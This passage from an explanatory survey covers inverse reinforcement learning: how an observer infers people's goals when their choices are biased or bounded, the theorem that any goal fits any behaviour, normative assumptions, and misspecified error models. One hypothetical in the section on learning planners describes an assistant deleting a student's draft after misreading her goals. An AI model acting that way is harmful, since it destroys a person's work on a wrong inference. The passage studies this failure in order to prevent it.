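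When the observer assumed ordinary Boltzmann noise instead of the person's actual bias, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. In one grid, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because a larger one lies beyond her planning range. The Boltzmann observer infers that the larger reward can't be worth much more to her than the nearby one. The loss of accuracy from this kind of mistake was far larger than the differences in accuracy between correctly modelled biases.

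A rough model of a person's bias may be enough to avoid the largest errors in inferring their goals. In many of Chan and colleagues' simulations, an observer who knew the type of bias but had its strength wrong did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann noise. Assuming the wrong form of short-sightedness also did less harm than leaving short-sightedness out of the model. But Chan and colleagues caution that an observer needs a precise model of the bias to learn more from a biased person than from a rational one. They even suggest training people to be short-sighted when they demonstrate a task to a robot, which would at least make the type of bias predictable.

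### When the best plan is hard to find

The Boltzmann rule makes the chance of an error depend on how much reward it loses, but ignores how hard the better option was to find. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) illustrates this with an agent that prefers an orange star to a blue one. The agent goes to the orange star in a maze where the path to it is easy to find, but to the blue star in a maze where finding that path takes a long search. Both mazes offer the same rewards at the same distances, so a Boltzmann model predicts the same choice in both and can explain the switch only as random error or a change in preferences.

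Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, model this kind of limit directly. Their simulated person searches for a plan until a randomly drawn budget runs out, walks to the most promising place found so far, and then plans again. The observer works in parallel:

1. It starts with many hypotheses, each of which combines a goal with a partial plan.
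2. As each action arrives, it extends the plans that have run out, using the same limited search.
3. It gives more weight to the hypotheses that match what the person did, and replaces those that have become very unlikely.

The approach can infer an agent's goal even when the agent fails to reach it. In one maze, where each key opens a single door, the agent uses its first key on the nearest door to a blue gem, when it should have collected two other keys first. The agent can no longer reach the gem, but the observer correctly infers that the gem was its goal.

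In a pilot study, eight people watched ten such walks, six of them inefficient or failed, and judged which gem the agent was trying to reach. Their average judgements correlated at 0.89 with this method's and 0.51 with Bayesian IRL's. In one walk, the agent turned back to fetch a key it needed for the blue gem. Bayesian IRL still rated a yellow gem more likely, because the Boltzmann rule treats undoing a step as a fairly common mistake.

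The tests of accuracy are harder to interpret. Three quarters of the way through each walk in the gem maze, the planning method ranked the right goal first in 74 per cent of cases. Bayesian IRL scored 33 per cent, which is chance level with three gems, but mainly because its planning calculations hadn't converged. When Zhi-Xuan and colleagues focused those calculations on the path the agent was going to take, its score rose to 80 per cent. The planning method kept a clear lead only early on, with 74 per cent against 44 after a quarter of the walk. The simulated walks also came partly from the model of planning that the method assumes. On walks by five people, it picked the right gem 79 per cent of the time. These were choices among three known goals, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that people's goals are endless and often only steps towards other goals.

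Jacob and colleagues go further and infer the budget itself, which can differ between people and between occasions. For person $i$,

$$\pi_i(a \mid s) = \sum_b p_i(b)\;\pi(a \mid s; R, b),$$

where $b$ is the amount of planning and $p_i(b)$ is how often she plans that much. Computing the sum would normally mean rerunning the planner for every possible budget. Jacob and colleagues avoid this by using planners that can stop at any time and return their best answer so far. A search that looks 20 steps ahead passes through every shorter search on the way, so one run covers all the budgets.

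Jacob and colleagues first tried the method on simulated agents in a maze with five exits. Each agent had a budget of between 1 and 20 steps that it could look ahead. The method recovered these budgets almost perfectly and predicted 44 per cent of the agents' next moves, compared with 20 per cent for a Boltzmann model. They attribute the remaining errors to the inferred rewards, which means that the method did not fully recover the agents' goals even with the right kind of error model and nearly perfect budgets.

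The gains on real behaviour were small. In chess, the method predicted 44.17 per cent of moves, against 43.77 per cent for a rival method that kept the length of the search fixed and adjusted how it explored. In a game where one player describes a colour so that another can pick it out from three, the method was ahead by a tenth of a point when players were grouped by skill and behind by almost a point when rounds were grouped by difficulty. The inferred budgets are more informative. In chess they rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed, as expected if they measure thinking. But everyone in the chess data was trying to win, and Jacob and colleagues had fixed the value of each position before they fitted the budgets. The test therefore shows that the method can detect effort in real people, but it does not show that the method can recover their goals.

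### Models trained on millions of choices

Researchers wrote all these models by hand, one bias or limit at a time. Training a model on a large enough record of human decisions might make this unnecessary. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a version of the language model Llama 3.1 further trained on 160 psychological experiments written out as text, with more than ten million choices by about 60,000 people. Centaur predicted the choices of people it had not seen before better than specialised psychological models did in all but one of the experiments compared. Its average score corresponds to a probability of about 0.64 for the response the person gave, compared with 0.57 for the specialised models. It also did better on a familiar task with a new cover story, and on a three-option gambling task, although its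 training had included no gambling tasks with exactly three options.

Centaur predicts what someone will do from a description of their situation, so it is a model of people's policies. IRL needs a planner, which also takes a reward function as input. The instructions in the experiments Centaur was trained on usually state a goal, such as winning as many points as possible, so an observer could write different goals into the instructions and see which one makes a person's recorded choices most likely. This would work only to the extent that the participants wanted to achieve the goals they were given. If some of them hurried to finish early, Centaur would have learned their haste as a typical human way of pursuing points.

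An ordinary language model has absorbed a great deal of writing about people, but it may still be a poor source of knowledge about their systematic errors, because it tends to overestimate how rational they are. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared several models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B, with a large dataset of human decisions. Both when simulating people and when predicting their choices, the models were closer than people actually are to expected value theory, which multiplies each payoff by its probability and picks the option with the highest total. People make a similar mistake about each other. When the models and human participants drew inferences about others from their decisions, their inferences were highly correlated. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models match people's expectations of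 how others act rather than their actual behaviour.

This also weakens the comparisons with human judges. If people overrate one another's rationality, an algorithm can agree closely with them and share the mistake. Evans and colleagues had themselves said that finding a better standard than human judgement was a priority.

The models that Liu and colleagues tested are now several generations old. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested successive versions of the main language models with experiments originally designed to reveal human biases. On questions of preference, larger and more advanced models answered more like people, but on questions of belief the advanced ones often gave the rational answer. These experiments tested the models' own answers, so they don't show whether newer models are better at recognising other people's errors.

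### Deciding what counts as a bias

The list of biases is open-ended. Chan and colleagues remark that people show a mixture of biases, including undiscovered ones, and Skalse and Abate hold that no realistic behavioural model will be free of misspecification. Some researchers therefore try to learn the bias from data along with the goal. Experiments can't simply complete the list, because testing a bias model on real people requires knowing their true reward functions. An experimenter could estimate those only from what people do or say, and the unknown biases may affect both. Chan and colleagues used simulated people for this reason.

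Each entry on the list also fixes in advance what counts as the person's mistake. Alice prefers the café when she is at home but the doughnut when she reaches the doughnut shop's door. The temptation model ranks the two by their undiscounted totals, 14 for the café and 4 for the doughnut, and so treats the doughnut as a lapse. That is a reasonable reading of most people's regrets, but her walk would look the same if she thought her plan to eat at the café was the mistake. Steinhardt and Evans raise the same problem for reflexes. If someone attacks a pilot in the cockpit and he hits back without thinking, it is debatable whether the blow is evidence of his values. Software that labels it as an ordinary action assumes that it is, and the IRL algorithm can't revise that assumption because it never observes the mental processes that led to the blow.

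Loss aversion is the clearest case, because Chan and colleagues model it by replacing the reward $R$ with a distorted version $f(R)$ and leaving the rest of the equation unchanged. As they note, this is equivalent to planning perfectly for the reward $f(R)$. Suppose the free road leaves the commuter five dollars better off than the toll road on two mornings out of three, and five dollars worse off on the third, when traffic makes her late. On average, the free road would gain her 1.67 dollars a day. But if a dollar lost counts three times as much to her as a dollar gained, the average becomes a loss of 1.67, and she takes the toll road. A navigation system will send her down the free road if it treats the extra weight on losses as a bias, but will keep her on the toll road if it treats that weight as part of her goal.

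## Telling goals from mistakes when neither is known

The commuter's aversion to losses may be a mistake or part of her goal, and we can't tell which by recording more of her driving. The methods described so far avoid this question by assuming a behavioural model, or a short list of them, before inferring the goal. An observer who doesn't know how she chooses has to infer her goals and her errors together.

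### The easy goal inference problem

Christiano removed the practical difficulties to isolate this one. In what he calls the *easy goal inference problem*, the observer has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable approximation to what she wants. The commuter's table would cover every toll and traffic jam, and her answer to every question about her route. Nobody could collect such a table. *What is ambitious value learning?*, an essay on the same problem, describes placing a person in an arbitrarily complicated simulation, with fake memories of her life so far, to see what she does. Watching her in more environments removes some of the ambiguity between reward functions, but it would add nothing here because the table already covers every environment.

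Christiano thinks the problem is still wide open. His argument has five steps:

1. Many important uses of AI will require better decisions than the best available human experts make. (Where matching an expert is enough, he agrees that IRL is clearly powerful.)
2. Engineers usually improve a model by making its predictions more accurate. A perfectly accurate model of a person leads to "human mimicry and no farther".
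3. To do better than the person, a system must know which parts of her behaviour to keep and which to throw out. In IRL this knowledge comes from the model of her mistakes, which is therefore "the main affair" and not an afterthought.
4. Existing models of mistakes mostly add noise to rational choice, but human decisions come from a tangle of interacting processes shaped by evolution. Writing down how people depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals is probably no easier than writing down a complete model of their behaviour.
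5. Ordinary machine learning can't fill the gap, because predictive accuracy gives no guidance on how to separate the good part of a decision from the bad part.

To improve on the commuter's ten trips, a system must first infer which were mistakes, the two on the free road or the other eight.

Steps 2 and 3 are hard to dispute. Step 4 is a judgement about how messy people are, and Christiano allows an exception for narrow tasks where people act roughly rationally and a simple error model is roughly right. He thinks driving from one place to another may be such a task, but designing a city or running a company probably isn't.

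The observer cannot avoid step 5 by looking up what the commuter would say about her ten trips after a month of reflection. Her table has an entry for that, but it also has entries for what she would say after a bad night or after a month with a persuasive friend, and the observer has to decide which answer to trust. Christiano expects that progress in cognitive science might not help either, and might only show that the question was badly defined. If there is a principled answer to what the human brain is optimising, he thinks it is most likely something like reproductive success, which nobody wants a helpful machine to pursue.

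### Any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved theorems about a similar worry in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They call the function $p$ that turns any reward function into a policy a person's *planner*, and it includes all her skill, bias and error. A *planner–reward pair* $(p,R)$ is compatible with an observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$.

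The results assume that the observer already knows the person's whole policy and how her environment works. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, and a policy specifies one action for each state. The results also cover behaviour that only looks random, so we can treat the commuter's ten mornings as ten states, eight with the toll road as the action and two with the free road.

The first theorem is that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, some planner $p$ gives $p(R) = \pi$. To prove it, let $p$ be the planner that returns $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. The commuter might want to save time, to waste it, or to see a particular bridge as often as possible, and for each of these goals some planner would produce her ten trips.

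Bayes' rule does not get around this. The probability of a policy given a reward function is

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_p P(\pi \mid R, p)\, P(p),$$

and an observer can't calculate it without $P(p)$, a prior over ways of choosing. Bayesian IRL gets an answer because it places the whole of this prior on Boltzmann-rational planners. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the situation to David Hume's claim that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra assumption.

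They also ask how badly a system could serve someone whose goals it doesn't know. The *regret* of a policy $\pi$ in state $s$ is the value it loses compared with the best possible policy:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,R)(s) = V^*_R(s) - V^\pi_R(s).$$

For any policy the system might follow,

$$\max_{R}\, \mathrm{Reg}(\pi,R)(s) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\, \max_{\pi',R}\, \mathrm{Reg}(\pi',R)(s).$$

Whatever policy the system follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest possible regret, $M$. Suppose policy $\pi'$ has regret $M$ under reward function $R$. Under $R$, the value of the system's policy lies between that of $\pi'$ and that of the best policy. If it is in the lower half of this range, the system's regret is at least $M/2$. If it is in the upper half, reverse the sign of every reward. Then $\pi'$ is the best policy, and the system's policy falls short of it by at least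 $M/2$.

In the commuter's case, suppose the system chooses her road for one morning. The most she can lose is 2, which happens if it picks a road worth −1 when the other is worth 1. If the system always picks the same road, she risks that full loss. If it tosses a coin, her expected loss is at most 1, half the maximum. A system that has her complete table but assumes nothing about how she chooses can't guarantee her a lower expected loss than the coin toss.

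Everitt and colleagues had already proved this bound in 2017 for a machine that sees a corrupted version of its reward. A reviewer for NIPS, the conference that published *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), saw little novelty in the paper's reuse of the bound and recommended more emphasis on the results about simplicity. Those results also matter more because a planner that ignores its input is a contrived explanation of anybody's behaviour, and scientists normally reject such explanations by preferring simple ones.

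### Why preferring simple explanations is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of an object. An observer following Occam's razor would then prefer the planner–reward pair with the shortest program.

Three *degenerate* pairs of a planner and a reward function fit the person's policy $\pi$ but explain nothing. The *indifferent* planner $p_\pi$ returns $\pi$ whatever the reward, so it fits even with a reward of zero everywhere. The *greedy* planner $p_g$ takes the action with the highest immediate reward. It produces $\pi$ when paired with the reward function $R_\pi$, which gives 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else. The *anti-greedy* planner $-p_g$ takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and it produces $\pi$ when paired with $-R_\pi$.

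For any planner $p$, we can define a planner $-p$ that treats each reward function as its opposite, so that $-p(R) = p(-R)$. Then $-p(-R) = p(R)$, because the two changes of sign cancel. So if any pair $(p,R)$ fits the person's behaviour, the reversed pair $(-p,-R)$ fits it equally well.

| Pair | What the commuter wants | How she chooses | What a helper would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable, $(p,R)$ | To save time at a fair price | Usually well, but she missed a turning twice | Take the toll road every morning |
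| Indifferent, $(p_\pi,0)$ | Nothing | By a fixed routine | Anything, since every road is equally good |
| Greedy, $(p_g,R_\pi)$ | To do exactly what she does | Perfectly | Repeat her ten trips |
| Anti-greedy, $(-p_g,-R_\pi)$ | To avoid whatever she does | As badly as possible | Take the other road every morning |
| Reversed, $(-p,-R)$ | To waste time and avoid a good deal | Usually badly, but she got it right twice | Take the free road every morning |

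A helper that accepts the greedy pair copies her, as in the second step of Christiano's argument, while one that accepts the anti-greedy or the reversed pair works against her with complete confidence.

The proof that the degenerate pairs are among the simplest has three steps:

1. Applying the planner to the reward function in any compatible pair yields the policy. A program for the pair therefore becomes a program for the policy with one short extra instruction.
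2. A program for the policy becomes a program for a degenerate pair with another short instruction, such as "always return this policy, and set every reward to zero".
3. Starting from the simplest compatible pair, an observer can therefore reach any of the degenerate pairs by adding at most some number of symbols, $c$. No compatible pair is shorter than a degenerate one by more than $c$.

This result depends on the programming language used to measure complexity. Someone could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the reasonable pair and every other pair needs an enormous program. An object's complexity in two languages differs by at most the length of a translator between them, but that translator can be arbitrarily long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the result to languages in which short programs can apply a planner, change a sign or find the largest of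 several numbers. Ordinary programming languages seem to qualify, though what makes a language reasonable in general is a long-standing open question.

A pair that is close to the shortest can also be far less probable than the shortest one. Suppose the simplest pair takes a million bits and the greedy pair takes 200 more. The difference is only 0.02%, but the usual simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit, so the greedy pair is about $10^{60}$ times less likely. A NIPS reviewer raised a related objection to the submitted version, that its constant could be large, and asked for an upper limit on it.

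To conclude that a preference for simplicity would lead an observer to a degenerate pair, Armstrong and Mindermann therefore need a further claim, that the reasonable pair is a good deal longer. They present this as a conjecture, because a formal definition of "reasonable" would probably solve the whole problem. They give three arguments for it:

- The reasonable pair has to contain the size of every bias in every situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The pair has to specify how much of each offer came from liking chocolate and how much from the irrelevant number.
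- Much of this information is not in the person's policy, because it depends on who is judging. Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In a well-known puzzle about gambles, people disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.
- People have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple procedure that turns behaviour into goals.

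The argument from history is suggestive at best, since people have often taken centuries to find a short answer. Disagreements between judges matter, but they may mean that several pairs are reasonable, not that a single reasonable pair has a long program.

The argument about the reversed pair doesn't depend on the conjecture. Even if the reasonable pair had the shortest program, reversing it would add only the few symbols that change the signs. The reversed program might not be longer at all, because a programmer can record the commuter's lost minutes as a penalty to minimize or as a negative reward to maximize, and neither version has to be shorter.

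Opposite goals can also fit the same action without such a perverse planner. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player who holds a full house, which loses only if her opponent has four tens. He has been betting confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and judge from the odds that she has the better hand. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win a large sum, and judge from his confidence that he has the four tens. The two reward functions are exact opposites, and she is rational in both cases. In practice, seeing how she plays when she knows his cards would help an observer identify her goal, but only because observers already assume a great deal about other people.

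Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. Limiting the complexity of only one part doesn't exclude both the indifferent pair, which has the simplest possible reward function, and the greedy pair, which has a very simple planner. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would rule out all three degenerate pairs, but not a mixture in which the commuter follows a fixed routine on some mornings and gets a point for whatever she does on the others. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem, as long as planners can read the program that computes the reward.

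### Would the same argument defeat physics?

One critic replied that the argument proves too much. A physical theory also has two parts, the laws of nature and the initial conditions, which together generate everything that happens. It too has degenerate versions, in which the initial conditions are an empty void and the laws list every event, or the initial conditions contain all of history and the laws do nothing. Each version is only slightly longer than the shortest description of events, yet few philosophers of science would conclude that simplicity is no guide to the laws of nature.

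The critic also found a gap in the case for the conjecture. Any program for a degenerate pair has to generate the commuter's policy. If the shortest way to generate it is to apply her real way of choosing to her real goals, the reasonable pair is shorter than the degenerate ones, and an observer who tries the shortest programs first will find it before them. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the reasonable pair is complex, but the policy is complex too, so they would have to show that some shorter program produces her behaviour without using her goals. Even so, the critic did not believe that simplicity would be enough, and expected future theories of the mind to have many parts, with people left to debate which of them a machine should be loyal to.

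Neither side has closed the gap, and the comparison with physics is less convincing. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong imagines a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could tell the two theories apart, but nobody needs to, since both give the same predictions. But two accounts of a person can agree on every prediction and still lead a helper to do opposite things. A commenter on the essay gives the example of someone who drinks coffee and has never tried heroin. On one account, coffee is a mistake she makes because she can't wake up without it. On another, avoiding heroin is the mistake, since she would show every sign of wanting it once she had tried it. Similarly, a helper who knew what the commuter would do in every possible situation would still have to choose a road.

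### Goals as a useful shorthand

Another reply, illustrated by the hockey match, is that goals summarise behaviour so efficiently that a machine looking for efficient summaries should find them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting people the *intentional stance*. We treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly.

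Armstrong argues that telling goals from mistakes comes easily only to something with a human theory of mind. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, he explains that people model others partly by using their own goals and reactions, which they don't have to write down. He compares this with explaining lightning by saying "Thor is angry", which seems simpler than the equations of electromagnetism because we understand anger from the inside. But a program that simulated an angry god would be much longer than one that solved the equations. He writes that an AI without human empathy could watch every video feed and predict people perfectly "and still conclude that humans are fully rational".

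This restates the earlier point about programming languages. If a language included human empathy as a basic instruction, the program for the reasonable pair might be very short. Choosing that language would mean deciding in advance to interpret people the way other people do.

A commenter called Veedrac objected that some preferences are facts, and that anyone who denied that he prefers a happy life to one of pure agony would be wrong. He compared a reward function to a temperature scale, which can give hotter things either higher or lower numbers. The two kinds of scale are about equally simple, but this arbitrary choice doesn't make heat subjective. Armstrong replied that a generic outside observer would not find any specific set of preferences in us, and that it is enough for us to recognise them through empathy and reflection.

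Veedrac's comparison explains why the reversed pair seems absurd. We know which end of the scale is bad because we know what suffering feels like. But that knowledge doesn't come from observed behaviour, so his objection is compatible with the theorem. Knowing what suffering feels like also settles only the clearest cases, and is unlikely to help us decide whether a commuter's two slow mornings were mistakes.

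### Normative assumptions

People often agree about what someone wants and where she went wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which go beyond a preference for simplicity and were not learned from observation alone. In *Normative assumptions need not be complex*, Armstrong defines a normative assumption as anything that distinguishes between planner-reward pairs compatible with the same behaviour. It can be a prior over pairs, a rule that everyone is fully rational, or something that uses details of the person or her situation.

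IRL has therefore always relied on such assumptions. Assuming that the commuter is Boltzmann-rational means assuming that her rarer choices are more likely to be mistakes. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) suggests narrower assumptions: anchoring in a particular experiment is a bias, people are at least weakly rational, and they often fail to think of actions they have never seen anyone take. Weak rationality rules out the anti-greedy planner and most reversed planners. For the commuter, someone might add that missing a turning is a mistake, or that a trip she soon regrets is weaker evidence of her goals than one she doesn't.

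A short assumption can pick out a complicated goal. Armstrong describes a rule that searches an agent's source code for one component that scores histories and another that uses those scores to choose actions. If the rule can confirm that the agent works this way, it returns the first component as the reward function, however long it is. The rule would find nothing in a human brain, but Armstrong hopes for a more elaborate version designed for people. His research agenda, the subject of Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), leaves most of the inference to the AI but requires people to build in the right assumptions.

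In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, a few labelled examples are enough because they let an algorithm interpret psychology papers, encyclopedias and novels, which contain a vast amount of information about preferences, beliefs and biases. Without those examples, the algorithm could treat every text as more behaviour. It could interpret "I wish I had taken the other road" as something the commuter says because it serves her purposes, much as a voter interprets a dishonest politician's speech. Armstrong argues that the impossibility result still applies when the algorithm has all this writing and every human's policy.

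In the pessimistic scenario, the labelled examples don't generalise. Anchoring, for instance, is formally very close to a matter of taste. Someone who offers more for chocolate after seeing a high number resembles someone who offers more after smelling the chocolate, and only human judgement makes the first a bias. The brain also uses the same parts for different functions, as when moral feelings about purity draw on disgust. An algorithm trained on the examples might then form a category of "preferences" that includes some biases and some beliefs. People could correct the errors they noticed, but the algorithm would make new ones wherever they hadn't supplied labels. Making it more intelligent wouldn't help, because it would already be sorting correctly by the wrong categories.

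A commenter on Armstrong's essay suggested a method that needs fewer assumptions. People discount the future more heavily in what they do than in what they say they approve of. If the same preferences underlie both, the difference must come from bias, so an observer could learn about a person's biases by comparing her actions with her judgements. The commuter might approve of the toll road every time she is asked and still take the free road twice. The observer needs fewer labels with this comparison, but still needs some. She has to assume that acting and approving draw on the same preferences, and then decide which is closer to them when they differ. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's assessments of their own values change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

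### Learning the planner from examples

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how well a system could infer people's goals with weak assumptions about the planner. They describe a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still finishes late. An algorithm that attributes this to a preference for immediate pleasure may infer that she enjoys long nights of writing. An assistant acting on that inference might delete her draft so that she could write it again. Shah and colleagues tried to avoid such errors by learning the planner itself instead of listing every human bias.

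They first assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and that her planner is fairly simple. Observing several tasks then gives information about one shared planner. As they note, this is a strong assumption, since people probably have different biases in different kinds of task. It also fails to rule out the reversed pair, because someone who always minimises $-R$ is just as consistent as someone who always maximises $R$. They therefore added one of two further assumptions:

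- *Some goals are known.* The system sees several tasks in which it knows the person's reward function. It learns her planner from those, then uses the planner to infer her rewards in the remaining tasks.
- *The person is close to optimal.* The system knows none of her rewards. It learns the planner and the rewards together, but starts from a nearly rational planner and departs from it to fit her behaviour.

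The demonstrators were simulated agents moving around a grid. Some squares had positive rewards and others had negative ones, and the agents sometimes slipped sideways when they moved. One agent was short-sighted, and two were hyperbolic discounters, one naive and one sophisticated. An overconfident agent underestimated the chance of slipping and walked close to dangerous squares, while an underconfident one took long detours around them.

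Shah and colleagues represented the planner with a *value iteration network*, a neural network whose layers imitate the repeated calculations a standard planner uses to work out how good each square is. Given a map and a reward function, it returns a policy. Because the whole network is differentiable, they were able to adjust either the network or the rewards, holding the other fixed, until the policies matched the agent's, and they did both.

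Learning the planner could give better estimates of the rewards than assuming the wrong bias. When the system assumed near-optimality instead of known goals, it also coped better with a range of biases. But in both settings, the errors from using a neural network as the planner far outweighed these gains, so an exact planner with a slightly wrong model of the agent did better overall. Shah and colleagues concluded that systems would need a middle ground between flexible learning and built-in knowledge of human biases, at least for the foreseeable future.

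That practical obstacle may not last. The results date from 2019, and Shah and colleagues expected their algorithms to improve along with neural planners. The two extra assumptions would remain, though, and both are normative. Assuming that people act nearly optimally requires a standard for judging their behaviour, and the assumption is least reliable where people most need help. Assuming that their goals are known in some practice tasks is easy with simulated agents, because a programmer writes the rewards. With real people, someone would have to say what a person wanted in those tasks. An experimenter could give the commuter points for reaching an office quickly in a driving game, but the commuter might plan differently in the game than on her real drive to work.

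### Could language models supply the assumptions?

When Armstrong described his optimistic scenario in 2020, the algorithm that would read all of human literature was mostly hypothetical. Language models have since trained on a large part of it, including many remarks about who made a mistake and why. A current model will very probably classify the commuter's missed turning as a mistake rather than as evidence that she loves wasting time. In practice, such judgments exclude the degenerate and reversed pairs.

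Using a language model to label mistakes does not contradict the theorem. The model learns by predicting text, so it learns how people talk about mistakes, which is part of human behaviour. The developer makes the normative assumption by treating the model's answers as correct labels. This may well be sensible, and it is far easier than writing down the assumptions by hand. But any flaws in the text's judgements carry over to the labels, and the developer must still decide whose judgements to use when cultures disagree.

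The robot that Merker and colleagues described in 2026, which asked people about features they might have neglected, already relied on a language model to judge which features were likely to matter. The model therefore supplied a normative assumption, though a modest one, because the person could then correct the robot with new demonstrations. Liu and colleagues found that models, like people, overestimate how rational people are. This similarity is partly encouraging, because the optimistic scenario requires models to judge as people do, but a helper that expects too much rationality will tend to mistake errors for goals.

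Developers also use human choices to turn a text predictor into an assistant. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), labellers compare a system's outputs and developers train it towards the ones labellers prefer. Developers usually model these comparisons as depending on the labeller's reward function, or on the value of each action if everything afterwards goes as well as possible. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) propose in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* that the comparisons also depend on what labellers believe the system can do. Someone comparing two routes for a self-driving car might prefer the slow road only because she doubts that the car can handle the fast one. If developers leave that belief out of their model of her choices, they will mistake her doubt for a preference for slow roads. The judgements used to train a language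 model at this stage therefore mix goals with beliefs, and separating them requires another assumption about planners.

No study up to 2026 seems to have directly tested whether a language model's judgements about mistakes help an IRL system recover people's goals more accurately. Such a test would be hard to design, because nobody knows real people's reward functions and simulated agents make only the mistakes that researchers have thought of. Researchers could measure how often the model agrees with human judges, or with what the commuter says about her own trips. High agreement would show that the model had learned how people tell goals from mistakes, but the test would still rely on the judges' own assumptions.

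## What happens when the model of human error is wrong

Even if everyone agrees on which of the commuter's choices are mistakes, an observer still has to describe how she makes them, and the description will be wrong somewhere. Skalse and Abate point out that a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and psychology. Researchers can already detect differences between human data and data generated from the standard behavioural models. Some *misspecification*, a mismatch between the assumed behavioural model and how the person chooses, is therefore unavoidable. IRL can improve as psychology does if a slightly wrong model leads to a slightly wrong goal, but better psychology may never be enough if a slightly wrong model can lead to the opposite goal.

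### Misread actions, knowledge and plans

The model can be wrong about a person's options as well as her biases. Steinhardt and Evans warn that an observer may assume someone can take an action that she can't, and then conclude that she values avoiding it. If the toll road accepts only electronic tags and the commuter has none, she takes the free road every morning. An observer who doesn't know she can't use the toll road infers that she would rather lose 20 minutes than pay five dollars.

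The algorithm can also be wrong about what a person knows. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an algorithm that assumes she knew the opening hours infers that she wanted a walk. Someone who takes a drug that is widely known not to work may believe that it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects, and each explanation implies a different goal. Forgetting is even harder to model. If a person keeps forgetting his passwords and resetting them, the algorithm may infer that he enjoys it.

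Long-term plans are hard to infer because most records are short. An internet company typically has brief snapshots of many people, not a continuous record of any one person. If 80 per cent of a thousand drivers take the toll road on a given day, each driver may take it eight days in ten, or 800 may always take it and 200 never. The first explanation suggests noise and the second suggests different goals. Even companies that follow one person for years see only part of each plan. They may record a student reading course notes every night but not the exam she was preparing for, which makes the reading look like a pastime.

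### A better fit with a worse goal

Engineers usually choose the model that predicts behaviour best, but Steinhardt and Evans explain how this can favour the wrong goal. In their example, someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on the hundredth. A model in which she simply enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model with the right goal that wrongly predicts two days off along the way gets only 98 correct. The first model is more accurate, and its mistake becomes visible only when circumstances change. For example, if a shortcut to her goal appears, it predicts that she will ignore the shortcut and carry on with the boring task.

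Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that the right goal should also predict the details. A student who wants to pass an exam reads different pages from one who reads for pleasure, so a detailed record might favour the true explanation. They find this reasonable but not reassuring, because linguists similarly expected models with the tree structure of grammar built in to predict the next word better than models that treated a sentence as a plain sequence, but the grammar-based models did worse. One possible remedy is to identify the few predictions that depend most on the goal and judge the model by those. For the person with the boring task, that would mean giving day 100 more weight than the other 99.

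Their hardest case is Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a fully effective treatment were available, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks. The theory that he values smoking accurately predicts his behaviour in a wide range of imagined situations, so testing more situations will not show that it is wrong. People reject that theory because of what they know about addiction, which is a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann described. The other cases are factual errors about a person's options, knowledge or plans, where it makes sense to ask how much harm an error of a given size does.

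### What it means for a model to be robust

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the question a mathematical form. Let $R^*$ be the person's true reward function, $g$ the way she really turns a reward function into a policy, and $f$ the behavioural model that the observer assumes. With unlimited data, the observer sees her complete policy, $g(R^*)$, and settles on a reward function $R_h$ that would produce the same policy under the assumed model:

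$$f(R_h) = g(R^*).$$

The model $f$ is *robust to misspecification* with $g$ if, for every $R^*$, every such $R_h$ is equivalent to $R^*$. Skalse and Abate also require that $f$ differs from $g$, that $f$ yields a reward equivalent to $R^*$ when $f$ is the correct model, and that $f$ can produce every policy that $g$ can.

Two reward functions are equivalent under the weaker criterion if they have the same best policies, and under the stronger one if they rank all policies in the same order. The table shows when each standard model meets these criteria despite being wrong.

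| Assumed model | Finds the right best policies | Finds the right ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal choice | Never | Never, and not even when the model is right |
| Boltzmann-rational | Only if the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | Only if the person is Boltzmann-rational with a different β |
| Maximum causal entropy | In some cases, which have no simple description | Only if the person maximises causal entropy with a different weight α |

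The assumption that people choose optimally fails because it allows for no error. If the set of actions a person chooses differs at all from the set that is optimal for her, the model infers a reward function with different best actions.

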